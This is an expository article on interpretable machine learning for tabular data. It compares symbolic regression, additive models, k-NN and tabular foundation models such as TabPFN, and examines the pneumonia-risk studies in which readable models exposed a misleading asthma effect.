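- **Top:** the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each input and sometimes a term for a pair of inputs.
- **Middle:** symbolic regression, a similar additive method that uses small neural networks, and polynomial regression that drops unhelpful terms.
- **Bottom:** k-NN, decision trees and three kinds of linear model.

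When the researchers compared accuracy scores instead of ranks, they found no significant difference between symbolic regression and the EBM. So among readable methods, choosing an equation lowers accuracy only slightly on average. The equations also usually predicted better than k-NN.

Part of k-NN's disadvantage came from how the researchers set it up. It did worst on tables with many columns relative to their number of rows, as the curse of dimensionality would predict. The researchers tuned only k, so irrelevant columns counted as much as relevant ones, whereas PySR first selected at most 12 columns. Using the same selection step for k-NN, or weighting its columns, might have closed some of the gap.

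Symbolic regression did especially well on small tables but fell in the rankings as the number of rows grew. Billa and colleagues suspected that the search was running out of time, so they tripled the limit on ten large tables, which made almost no difference. The chosen formulas stayed short even when there was enough data to support longer ones. The researchers concluded that the rule for choosing a formula from the front penalised complexity too heavily. On large tables, then, choosing shorter formulas reduced accuracy, and a user could recover some of it by accepting a longer formula.

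The researchers also tested prediction outside the range of the data by withholding a quarter of the outcomes at a time, such as the highest quarter. k-NN could not predict beyond its stored outcomes, while symbolic regression and the two additive methods still ranked highest.

The results for yes-or-no outcomes were much less clear. The EBM had a slight lead, a simple probability method called naive Bayes did badly, and the other methods, including k-NN, had overlapping results. Predicting a yes-or-no outcome from similar cases may therefore sacrifice little accuracy compared with other readable methods, though these tests did not include symbolic regression.

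Billa and colleagues count k-NN as interpretable because a user can trace each prediction to stored cases. They add that a user could "in principle" understand the model's behaviour on the whole data set by examining those cases. With thousands of rows, hardly anyone could do this in practice. Billa and colleagues did not measure how well people understood any of the methods, and they included no black-box models.

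### Predictors that read the whole table

The most accurate predictors for tables now also predict from stored examples. For many years the usual choice was a large set of decision trees, trained separately for each table, but tabular foundation models are now more accurate on standard tests. A user gives such a model the whole training table along with the new rows, and it predicts the missing outcomes without changing its parameters. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists several families of these models, including TabPFN, TabICL and TabDPT.

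TabPFN, from the German company Prior Labs, learns this skill from artificial tables. A program generates tables with many kinds of relation between the columns. The network is given some rows with their outcomes and is trained to predict the outcomes of others. After training on many of these tables, it can do the same with a real table from a hospital or a bank.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the current version, released in September. It is a transformer with 220 million parameters and predicts in these steps:

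1. It converts each cell into a list of numbers. These reflect the cell's value and its rank among the training values in the same column.
2. It combines the cells of each row into a summary of 1,024 numbers.
3. It compares the summaries by attention. The training rows exchange information with one another, and each new row draws information from the training rows.
4. For a choice between classes, it gives every training row a weight and takes a weighted vote of their known classes.
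5. It repeats the process on eight rearranged versions of the table and combines the results.

The ranks in the first step deal with a problem from the planetary example, where switching to logarithms changed which planets were the neighbours of Ceres. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the values, so the ranks stay the same. The network also receives the values, because ranks alone would lose the sizes of the gaps between values.

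The vote in the fourth step closely resembles weighted k-NN. In its simplest form, if sᵢ is the score for how well training row i matches the new row, the weight is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Suppose three patients have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the first and third had a disease. The three patients' weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the predicted probability of the disease is 0.67 + 0.09 = 0.76. For a numerical outcome, the network instead gives a probability for each of many ranges of values.

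TabPFN differs from k-NN mainly in how it measures the similarity between rows. A k-NN user chooses a distance measure in advance, whereas TabPFN derives one from the table, so adding or removing other rows can change how similar two patients appear. Because the network can learn to ignore an irrelevant column, it avoids the weakness of plain k-NN in Billa and colleagues' test.

It also makes the neighbours less informative. A user could list the training rows with the largest weights, but those weights come from many layers of calculation on 1,024 numbers per row. The list would not explain why the network treated two patients as alike, whereas with k-NN anyone can calculate the distance by hand. TabPFN doesn't summarise the data either. It can process the training rows once and save the results for later queries, but these results are another form of the stored examples, and they take up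 more space as the table grows.

### How far ahead the table models are

TabArena, the main benchmark for such models, has 51 tables selected from 1,053 candidates and rates methods with Elo points, as in chess. TabPFN-3.5 is 84 points ahead of Google's TabFM, which corresponds to winning about 62 per cent of comparisons, and needs a tenth of the time. It is 130 points ahead of the strongest version of AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models. A variant of TabPFN-3.5 that does more computation for each prediction ranks first among 89 entries.

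TabPFN models have improved quickly. The first could handle 1,000 rows. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reported the best results on tables with up to 10,000 rows, and *TabPFN-3* (May 2026) led its competitors by 100 points on part of TabArena. TabPFN-3.5 accepts a million rows, and even its fast version is about 150 points ahead of TabPFN-3.

A harder benchmark, BeyondArena, includes tables where the new rows come from a later date or from a group missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall, but carefully tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks still do better on these two kinds of table and on very large ones. However, Prior Labs found that its model matched the best competing models on tables with up to 100,000 rows.

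These results don't directly show how much accuracy would be lost by using an equation. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* lists k-NN, as a simple baseline, and the EBM among the TabArena methods, but no equation finder. Billa and colleagues tested equations but none of the table models. The loss is probably larger than in 2021, because the black boxes have improved so much since then, but measuring it reliably would require running both kinds of method on the same tables.

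### The search is NP-hard

An equation finder may also miss a good formula. Marco Virgolin and Solon Pissis proved in 2022 that symbolic regression is NP-hard.

Finding the best formula can be hard even for a table with a single row. Suppose the inputs are 6, 10 and 15, the outcome is 31, and the program may only add inputs together, using each any number of times. The formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ gives exactly 31. If the outcome is 29, no formula works. A person can check this by hand when the numbers are few and small, but deciding whether a long list of large numbers can add up to a given total is an NP-hard problem. A program that always found the best formula quickly would also solve that problem quickly.

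The proof concerns the worst case, and scientists' tables may be much easier. Finding the best weights for even a tiny neural network is also NP-hard, yet people train useful networks every day. The user of an equation finder can measure a formula's accuracy on new data, but usually can't be sure whether the search missed a better one. k-NN avoids this uncertainty because it doesn't search for a formula.

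### When noise hides the formula

The second limit comes from noise in the data, so a faster computer would not remove it. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2022), Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues showed that above a certain level of noise, no method can identify the true formula from the data alone.

Their argument uses description length, which counts both the model and its errors. The true formula leaves smaller errors than a constant, but takes longer to describe. As noise increases, the errors under both models grow and the true formula's advantage shrinks. Eventually the constant gives the shorter description, and someone who has only the data has no reason to prefer the true formula. This happens on average when the standard deviation of the noise reaches

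s = σ / √(exp((2Δ + (p − 1) ln N) / N) − 1)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes before noise, N is the number of rows and p is the number of constants in the true formula. Δ is the extra length of the true formula's description compared with the constant's, leaving out the values of the constants. For a formula with three constants and a Δ of 20 natural units, the limits are:

| Rows | Noise at the limit, as a multiple of σ |
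|---|---|
| 25 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 2.68 |

The true formula can become impossible to identify well before this point, because another wrong formula may rank above it first. In one of the researchers' experiments, with 100 rows, this began at a noise level of about 0.6 and happened in nearly every data set above 2.

In the same experiments, a formula predicted better than a neural network when the data had little noise. The formula with the shortest description was then the true one, and it predicted as well as the noise allowed. The network, trained on the same data, stopped improving at some point because it had to interpolate between the data points. With a lot of noise, the chosen formula was wrong but predicted about as well as the network. Accuracy on noisy data is therefore poor evidence that a formula is true.

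This limit is less damaging to equation finding than it sounds, because it applies to someone who knows nothing beyond the data. A scientist can rule out formulas whose units don't match or that contradict established theory. More rows also raise the limit, as the table shows. A neighbour method avoids the limit, but only because it never tries to identify a formula.

### A short formula and a long one

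Even a correct formula is useful as an explanation only if people can understand it. For each of their 12 scientific data sets, Aldeia and colleagues print the formula on the Pareto front that is closest to the accepted law or model. These formulas range from 3 to 29 nodes, and half have ten or fewer.

One of the shortest is the law that the programs did recover. The astronomer Henrietta Leavitt found that certain pulsating stars are brighter the longer they take to pulse:

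M = −0.94 × log P

M is the star's magnitude, which is lower for brighter stars, and P is the period of its pulses. A reader can see the whole relation at once. The formula counts as three nodes, apparently because the table already contained the logarithm of the period.

The formula for Planck's law, which describes the radiation from a hot object, has 24 nodes:

B = 0.023 × log(√(ν + 0.38) − 0.04) − 0.31 × (ν + 0.3)/(T + 0.94) + 0.41

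Here ν is the frequency and T the temperature, both standardised. The equation's R² rounds to 1.00. A physicist might notice that the equation loosely resembles the logarithm of Planck's law at high frequencies, which contains a multiple of log ν minus a multiple of ν/T. Someone who didn't know the law would probably learn little from the equation.

Even so, that reader could find a serious fault. The formula divides by zero when T is −0.94, so its predictions grow without limit as the temperature approaches 0.94 standard deviations below the average. Anyone who knows some algebra can spot this in the formula, whereas finding such a fault in a neural network would take a test at the right temperature.

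### Closed form and transparency

A closed-form expression is built from a limited number of standard operations. Krzysztof Kacprzyk and Mihaela van der Schaar (2024), in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, argue that closed form doesn't guarantee that people can understand a model, even when its length is limited. They propose combining arithmetic with curves that a person reads from a graph, under rules that keep the result transparent.

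The longest formula in the 2025 benchmark supports their argument by showing that a curve with no formula can be easier to understand than a closed-form expression. It describes the light of a supernova using a single input, and it has three sines, one of which contains an exponential. Because there is only one input, a graph would show the rise and fall of the light immediately, while a reader has to work it out from the formula.

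Equation finders can meet part of this objection. A user can forbid sines inside other functions, penalize unfamiliar operations more heavily, or pick a shorter formula from the front and see how much accuracy it loses. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's own method still searches for an expression, with plotted curves among its building blocks. A user can also differentiate a formula that is hard to grasp at a glance, check it for impossible values and send it to a colleague in one line. But Cava Lab acknowledges that what counts as intelligible depends on the user and the context, so no setting will make every formula clear to everyone.

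### Brevity and mechanism

In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) criticise how papers on equation discovery use the word "interpretable". Most of the papers they reviewed took it to mean "sparse", or having few terms, often without defining it. Others used it for equations whose behaviour is easy to predict over a wide range of inputs, or for equations whose terms have a known physical meaning.

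Rowan and Doostan argue that scientists mainly want to understand the mechanism that produces the data. They think sparsity is often unnecessary because a long equation can explain the mechanism if each term stands for a known process, while a short equation doesn't explain it if its terms correspond to nothing known. They also doubt that a program can make discoveries that are both new and interpretable, because people need prior knowledge to recognise a mechanism.

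The criticism applies to most ordinary tables. A seven-symbol formula for crime rates may predict accurately without explaining why crime rises. If one of its inputs is only correlated with the real cause, a policy based on the formula could fail.

But a short formula can be valuable before anyone knows the mechanism. In 1888 Johannes Rydberg published a formula for the wavelengths of light that elements emit, based on patterns in the measurements. Niels Bohr explained the formula for hydrogen in 1913 with a model of the atom. By Rowan and Doostan's standard, the formula became interpretable only then, although it had not changed. They are right that understanding came from the theory, but the formula gave Bohr an exact pattern to explain. A table of stored wavelengths would not have done that until someone found the pattern in it.

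## Pneumonia risk: what a readable model showed and what similar patients would show

A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia has to decide whether to admit the patient or send them home with antibiotics. Hospital care costs far more and has dangers of its own, but some patients will die without it. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh tried to predict which patients were at low risk. Some of their models predicted deaths accurately but could have led doctors to send home patients who needed intensive care. The researchers noticed the danger because they could read one of the models.

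### Eight methods and 14,199 patients

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11 per cent of the patients had died. The records covered 46 variables, including age, other diseases, breathing rate, blood tests and chest X-rays. The methods included a neural network, a program that learned if-then rules, k-NN, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability.

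For k-NN, the researchers used straight-line distance with every variable scaled to the same range. They tried values of k from 10 to 800 and chose 400. A very small k would have made the risk estimates too coarse. With k = 5, the share of neighbours who died can be 0 or 20 per cent but nothing in between, and most patients' risk lies between those two values.

Doctors needed to know how many deaths to expect among the patients a model rated as low-risk. The researchers therefore used each model to select a given share of patients as the most likely to survive, then counted how many of them had died. The table gives averages over repeated random splits of the data.

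| Share of patients picked as safest | Deaths among them, neural network | Deaths among them, k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 2.9% | 3.4% |

k-NN did worse than the neural network at every level, though not by much. In the main test, all eight methods were within one percentage point of one another. Cooper and colleagues used a basic version of k-NN and noted that a better distance measure might improve it.

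The models differed far more in size. The smallest used nine variables and ten fitted numbers, so a doctor could have calculated its prediction on paper. The researchers counted 620,362 numbers for k-NN, because it needed every entry in the training records.

All the records came from patients admitted to hospital. To use the models to decide whom to admit, the researchers had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The cleanest test would have been to send patients home at random, including severely ill ones, but that would have been unethical.

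### The asthma rule

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how the rule learner worked. One of its rules was that a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 was at low risk. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strength of the rules on each side. The researchers could also set how much worse it was to call a patient who died "low risk" than to call a survivor "high risk".

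With equal penalties for both kinds of error, the program classified 89.9 per cent of test patients correctly, but nearly 10 per cent of those it called low-risk had died. When the researchers made the penalty for missing a death 30 times as large, the program classified only 44.6 per cent correctly. But it called 1,521 patients low-risk, about a third of the total, and only 15 of them had died. The doctors wanted this 1 per cent death rate, so the second model was more useful despite its much lower overall accuracy.

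The rule sets in the 1997 comparison averaged 204 rules. Few people could keep that many in mind, but a doctor can read and question each one separately. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one rule learned from the pneumonia data was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule reflected a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually put asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. The models had learned

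the risk of death, given asthma **and the care that asthmatics usually received**

but the admission decision depended on

the risk of death, given asthma **and treatment at home**.

The two 1990s papers don't mention the asthma rule, and Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthmatics went into intensive care. The story therefore depends on the account of people who worked on the study, including Caruana. The explanation is medically plausible, and the same pattern later appeared in a model that the group published in much more detail.

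The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the pattern too. They could have corrected it for asthma, for example by retraining it without that variable, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care, and the network might have recommended sending them home. The team decided to go forward only with readable models such as logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but correcting it only required changing one weight.

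### How much accuracy did they give up?

The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Caruana and colleagues write that on one data set the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. These figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). That study used a different group of 2,287 patients, some of whom doctors had treated at home, and predicted severe complications and certain intensive-care admissions as well as deaths.

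The gap between the neural network and logistic regression overstates how much worse the readable models were. Logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 patients but only 0.774 when trained on 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. The rule learner, with 35 rules, scored 0.851, and the neural network's 0.863 was not significantly better. On the larger set of hospital patients, the neural network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02.

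### A sum of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model. Like logistic regression, it adds up a contribution from each input, but the contribution can follow a curve and doesn't have to be a straight line. The version with pairwise terms is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here p is the probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. A doctor can see each one-input f as a curve on a graph and each two-input f as a coloured map. The explainable boosting machine, which came first in Billa and colleagues' ranking of readable methods, is a later implementation of the same kind of model.

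The program builds each curve from many small decision trees that all use the same single variable. It then searches for pairs of variables that explain some of the remaining error. For the pneumonia data it kept ten of 1,035 pairs, which gave the model 56 terms. In the map for age and cancer, the added risk from cancer is highest for the youngest adults, a pattern that two separate curves could not represent.

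A doctor can calculate a prediction by hand from the graphs. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 per cent risk. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35 and a temperature above 41.5 degrees adds about 1. If the other terms are zero, the total is −0.85, and

p = 1 / (1 + exp(0.85)) = 0.30

so this patient has a 30 per cent risk of dying.

The additive model was at least as accurate as the black boxes in the comparison:

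| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (decision trees added one after another) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.858 |

The differences are small. Most of the additive model's lead over logistic regression came from learning the shapes of its curves from the data. Logistic regression had used ranges chosen by medical experts, such as ages 40 to 54, and the additive model lost about 0.01 when it had to use the same ranges.

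The researchers also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using nearly 4,000 variables. The additive model again matched the best black-box model, with an AUC of 0.783. But nobody is likely to study thousands of graphs, so they explained individual predictions by listing the terms that contributed most to a patient's risk. With that many variables, an additive model loses part of its advantage over k-NN, because people mostly see explanations of single predictions, which k-NN can also provide.

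### Redrawing the asthma term

In the additive model, asthma also lowered the predicted risk of death, and this time the pattern appeared on a graph. A doctor can delete or redraw the asthma term without changing any other curve. If asthma contributes −0.3 (an invented figure) for a patient who would otherwise be at the baseline of −2.2, the total is −2.5 and the predicted risk is 7.6 per cent. Deleting the term raises that risk to 10 per cent, and changing the term to +0.5 raises it to 15 per cent.

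The doctor can't determine from the data which value is right, because the data contain no asthmatics treated at home. Deleting the term also doesn't remove every trace of asthma, because another variable counts how many diseases a patient has, including asthma. If someone deleted the asthma column and retrained the model, related variables such as wheezing might take over part of the false effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves can change in this way and describe correlations, not causes.

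The graphs revealed problems that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, perhaps because these patients got help sooner or received more intensive care. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found that the data contained no heart rates in that range. The hospitals' database had recorded all normal and missing values as zero.

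The curve for age rose suddenly at about 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in activity or insurance. They suggest that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or that it could be an artefact of the model. The graph gave them specific jumps to investigate, but it couldn't show which explanation was right.

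### Ten similar patients who survived

None of these papers shows what a doctor would have seen if k-NN had displayed its neighbours, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a 46-year-old with asthma and pneumonia arrives at a hospital with a breathing rate of 30 breaths a minute and a temperature of 38.9 degrees. No doctor would read 400 records, so the program displays the ten nearest.

| Invented patient | Age | Asthma | Breaths per minute | Temperature (°C) | Outcome |
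|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Yes | 30 | 38.8 | Survived |
| 2 | 47 | Yes | 31 | 39.0 | Survived |
| 3 | 44 | Yes | 29 | 38.9 | Survived |
| 4 | 48 | Yes | 30 | 38.6 | Survived |
| 5 | 46 | Yes | 28 | 39.2 | Survived |
| 6 | 43 | Yes | 31 | 38.7 | Survived |
| 7 | 49 | Yes | 32 | 38.9 | Survived |
| 8 | 45 | Yes | 33 | 39.1 | Survived |
| 9 | 50 | Yes | 29 | 38.5 | Survived |
| 10 | 42 | Yes | 30 | 39.3 | Survived |

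With k = 10, the predicted risk of death is zero. The doctor can check that the records are accurate and the patients are similar, and may be reassured that the program took asthma into account. But all ten patients survived with intensive care, so sending this patient home could be fatal.

All ten neighbours could realistically have asthma. In the 1997 study, ages ran from 18 to 106 and every variable was scaled to the same range, so a difference in asthma added as much to the squared distance as an age gap of 88 years. The closest matches for an asthmatic would therefore tend to be other asthmatics. A doctor would normally want such matches, but they include no patients without asthma for comparison.

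Comparing whole groups would make the pattern visible. These numbers are also invented:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 9,000 | 1,020 | 11.3% |
| Asthma | 800 | 40 | 5.0% |
| Asthma, intensive care | 720 | 18 | 2.5% |
| Asthma, ordinary ward | 80 | 22 | 27.5% |

The top two rows summarize the data, and they contradict what doctors know about asthma. That contradiction would prompt someone to ask how the hospitals had treated these patients. The bottom two rows suggest an answer, but they don't give a precise estimate of the risk at home, since doctors may have had reasons for putting those 80 patients on an ordinary ward.

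A doctor who already suspected a problem could get similar information from k-NN by changing a patient's asthma entry from "yes" to "no" and running the program again. If the predicted risk rose from zero to 10 per cent, that would be a clear warning. A computer could repeat this for every variable and every patient and plot the averages. The same procedure works on a neural network, so people can check a black box for simple patterns without being able to read it. However, the averages can hide effects that depend on a combination of variables, and finding a fault this way doesn't provide a curve that someone could redraw to fix it.

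k-NN is easy to change in a cruder way. A hospital could remove every asthmatic from the stored records, much as an EpiForecast user can switch off past episodes. The program would then compare asthmatics with similar patients who don't have asthma, and would probably still underestimate their risk.

### What a full record can add

Showing similar patients has an advantage that the table above leaves out. A medical record contains much more than a model's inputs, so if the doctor could open the ten patients' full records, they would find intensive care mentioned in each one. This could explain the odd pattern that the doctor can see, but not explain, from the asthma curve alone. It works if the system keeps the full records available and the doctor has time to read them.

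Many researchers regard predictors of this kind as interpretable. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) counts instance-based models as one of three main families of interpretable models, alongside those based on rules and on the importance of each input. Billa and colleagues class k-NN as "algorithmically transparent", meaning a person can follow its procedure, and additive models as "decomposable", meaning a person can understand each part separately. In the asthma case, the doctor could follow k-NN's procedure and still miss the problem.

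Similar cases are also a natural form of evidence for doctors, who learn from case histories, and for lawyers, who argue from precedents. Some medical researchers have chosen k-NN because they expected clinicians to accept a method that resembles their own reasoning. The explanation is faithful, since the neighbours shown are the ones that determined the prediction.

In 1999 Caruana and other colleagues proposed using cases to explain models that don't predict from stored cases. Their method uses the trained model to measure how similar two patients are. For a neural network, patients count as similar if they produce similar activity inside it. The program then displays the training patients most similar to the new one. This helps a doctor see which patients the network treats alike, but the link to the prediction is weaker than in k-NN, because the network doesn't calculate its answer from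 those patients' outcomes. *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005) presents another system for the same purpose.

The nearest case isn't always the most useful one to show. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, recommend choosing cases for how well they explain the prediction, and note that users may not see why a case is relevant. For example, a sicker patient who recovered at home is stronger evidence for sending someone home than an equally sick patient who did. For the asthmatic patient, the most useful addition would be a similar patient without asthma who died, but a display of nearest neighbours leaves that patient out.

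### Do examples improve decisions?

In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey noted that there had been surprisingly little research on using cases to explain predictions. They built a system that predicted people's blood-alcohol levels and compared case-based explanations of its predictions with rule-based ones. The case-based explanations scored significantly better. However, people can prefer an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

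Later experiments also measured decisions, with conflicting results. In 2021 Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tested advice on managing diabetes, given with rules, with examples or with no explanation. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Both rules and examples made people more likely to follow the advice, even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation. The researchers suggested this was because both kinds of explanation covered only a single decision and not the reasons or causes behind it. Those were also missing from the cases of the ten asthmatic patients.

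Examples can also make errors look more acceptable. In experiments that Eoin Kenny and colleagues published in 2021, people judged a neural network's readings of handwritten digits. When a reading was wrong, people who also saw similar training examples considered it less wrong than people who did not.

A 2023 study by Valerie Chen and colleagues was more favourable to examples. Participants thought aloud while making predictions with an AI system's help on two tasks. Showing them which inputs mattered most did not improve their decisions and made them rely on the system too much. Those who saw similar examples made better decisions than those who saw the important inputs, and they did better with the system than either did alone. Participants could use their own knowledge to judge whether the examples supported the prediction.

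So examples seem to help when people can recognise a bad match. In the asthma case, the matches are good but the outcomes are misleading, which is harder to notice. These experiments did not test that situation, so they can't show how often doctors would detect the problem.

### Should high-stakes predictors be readable?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would itself be a readable model and could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user may not know which. Rudin also disputed that readable models are usually less accurate on tables with meaningful columns. She gave the example of a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicted rearrest about as well as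 COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts.

The pneumonia results fit this argument well, since the additive model matched or beat the black boxes and exposed a dangerous error. But Rudin also counts models that reason from similar cases as interpretable, and the asthma example suggests that seeing similar cases isn't always enough. In a talk on machine learning in health care, Caruana (2017) set a stricter condition, that an expert must be able to understand and edit a model before anyone uses it on patients. Inspecting ten neighbours wouldn't meet that condition unless the expert could also see how risk varies across the whole group.

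One objection is that even a small loss of accuracy can be expensive. Cooper and colleagues (2005) found that the neural network would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, while doctors had sent home 280. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome. The researchers estimated that each percentage-point reduction in pneumonia admissions by American emergency departments would save $89 million a year, and concluded that the most accurate models were worth seeking.

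However, doctors had treated 132 of those 394 patients in hospital, and the estimate assumes that they would have done equally well at home. For asthmatics who needed intensive care, this assumption is the same mistake that the learned rules had revealed. The 2005 study reduced this problem by counting certain intensive-care admissions as dire outcomes, so that successful treatment was less likely to make a seriously ill patient look low-risk.

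The philosopher Alex John London made a different case against requiring explanations, also in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and testing had shown that it was effective. On this view, a hospital should ask for good evidence that a predictor helps patients, whether or not the predictor is readable.

The misleading models in the pneumonia study passed a test on 4,352 patients outside the training data, because those patients had received the same care as the ones in it. A trial in which only some doctors used the model would be better evidence. Cooper and colleagues cite a trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. But a trial of that size might include too few asthmatics to reveal a danger specific to them. Even if it did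 reveal the danger, some asthmatics would already have gone home, whereas a doctor could find the problem beforehand by reading the asthma rule.
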